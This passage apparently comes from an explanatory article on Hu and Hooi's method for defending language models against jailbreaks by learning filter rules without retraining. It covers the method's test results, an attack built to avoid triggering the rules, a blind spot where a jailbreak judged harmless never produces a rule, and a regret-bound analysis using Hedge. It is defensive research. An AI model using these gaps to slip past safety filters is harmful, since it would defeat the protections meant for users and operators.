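The system deletes duplicates and keeps at most four rules of each type. It never retrains a model, so a company can use it with a model it can access only through another company's servers. Hu and Hooi tested it on 520 harmful requests and four families of attack, counting attacks that succeeded before any rule existed. They report that it substantially reduced successful attacks on several models without hurting performance on ordinary tasks, and that refusals of harmless prompts didn't increase as the list grew. It also remained effective against an attack designed to avoid triggering the rules.

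The tests made learning easier by giving each family of attacks its own stream, starting from an empty list, so the system had only one family to learn at a time. Under this design, a jailbreak labelled harmless never leads to a rule, however bad the answer. The judge scores each response before the system returns it, so the system could withhold responses judged harmful, but the published procedure returns them anyway.

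Hu and Hooi list the method and the experiments as their contributions, but no regret bound. If the judge never erred and one rule always stopped a whole type of disguise, the system could fail at most once per type, or 50 times for 50 types, however many requests arrived. But real rules are less reliable, and jailbreakers can invent new types.

A regret bound is possible in principle too. Suppose a company wrote 100 candidate rules in advance and treated every combination of them as a separate filter. Even with 2¹⁰⁰ filters, Hedge's regret bound over a million requests would be only about 5,900. The company would need an efficient way to run Hedge on so many filters. The larger obstacle is that the most valuable rules are for jailbreaks nobody has seen yet, so the company can't write them in advance.
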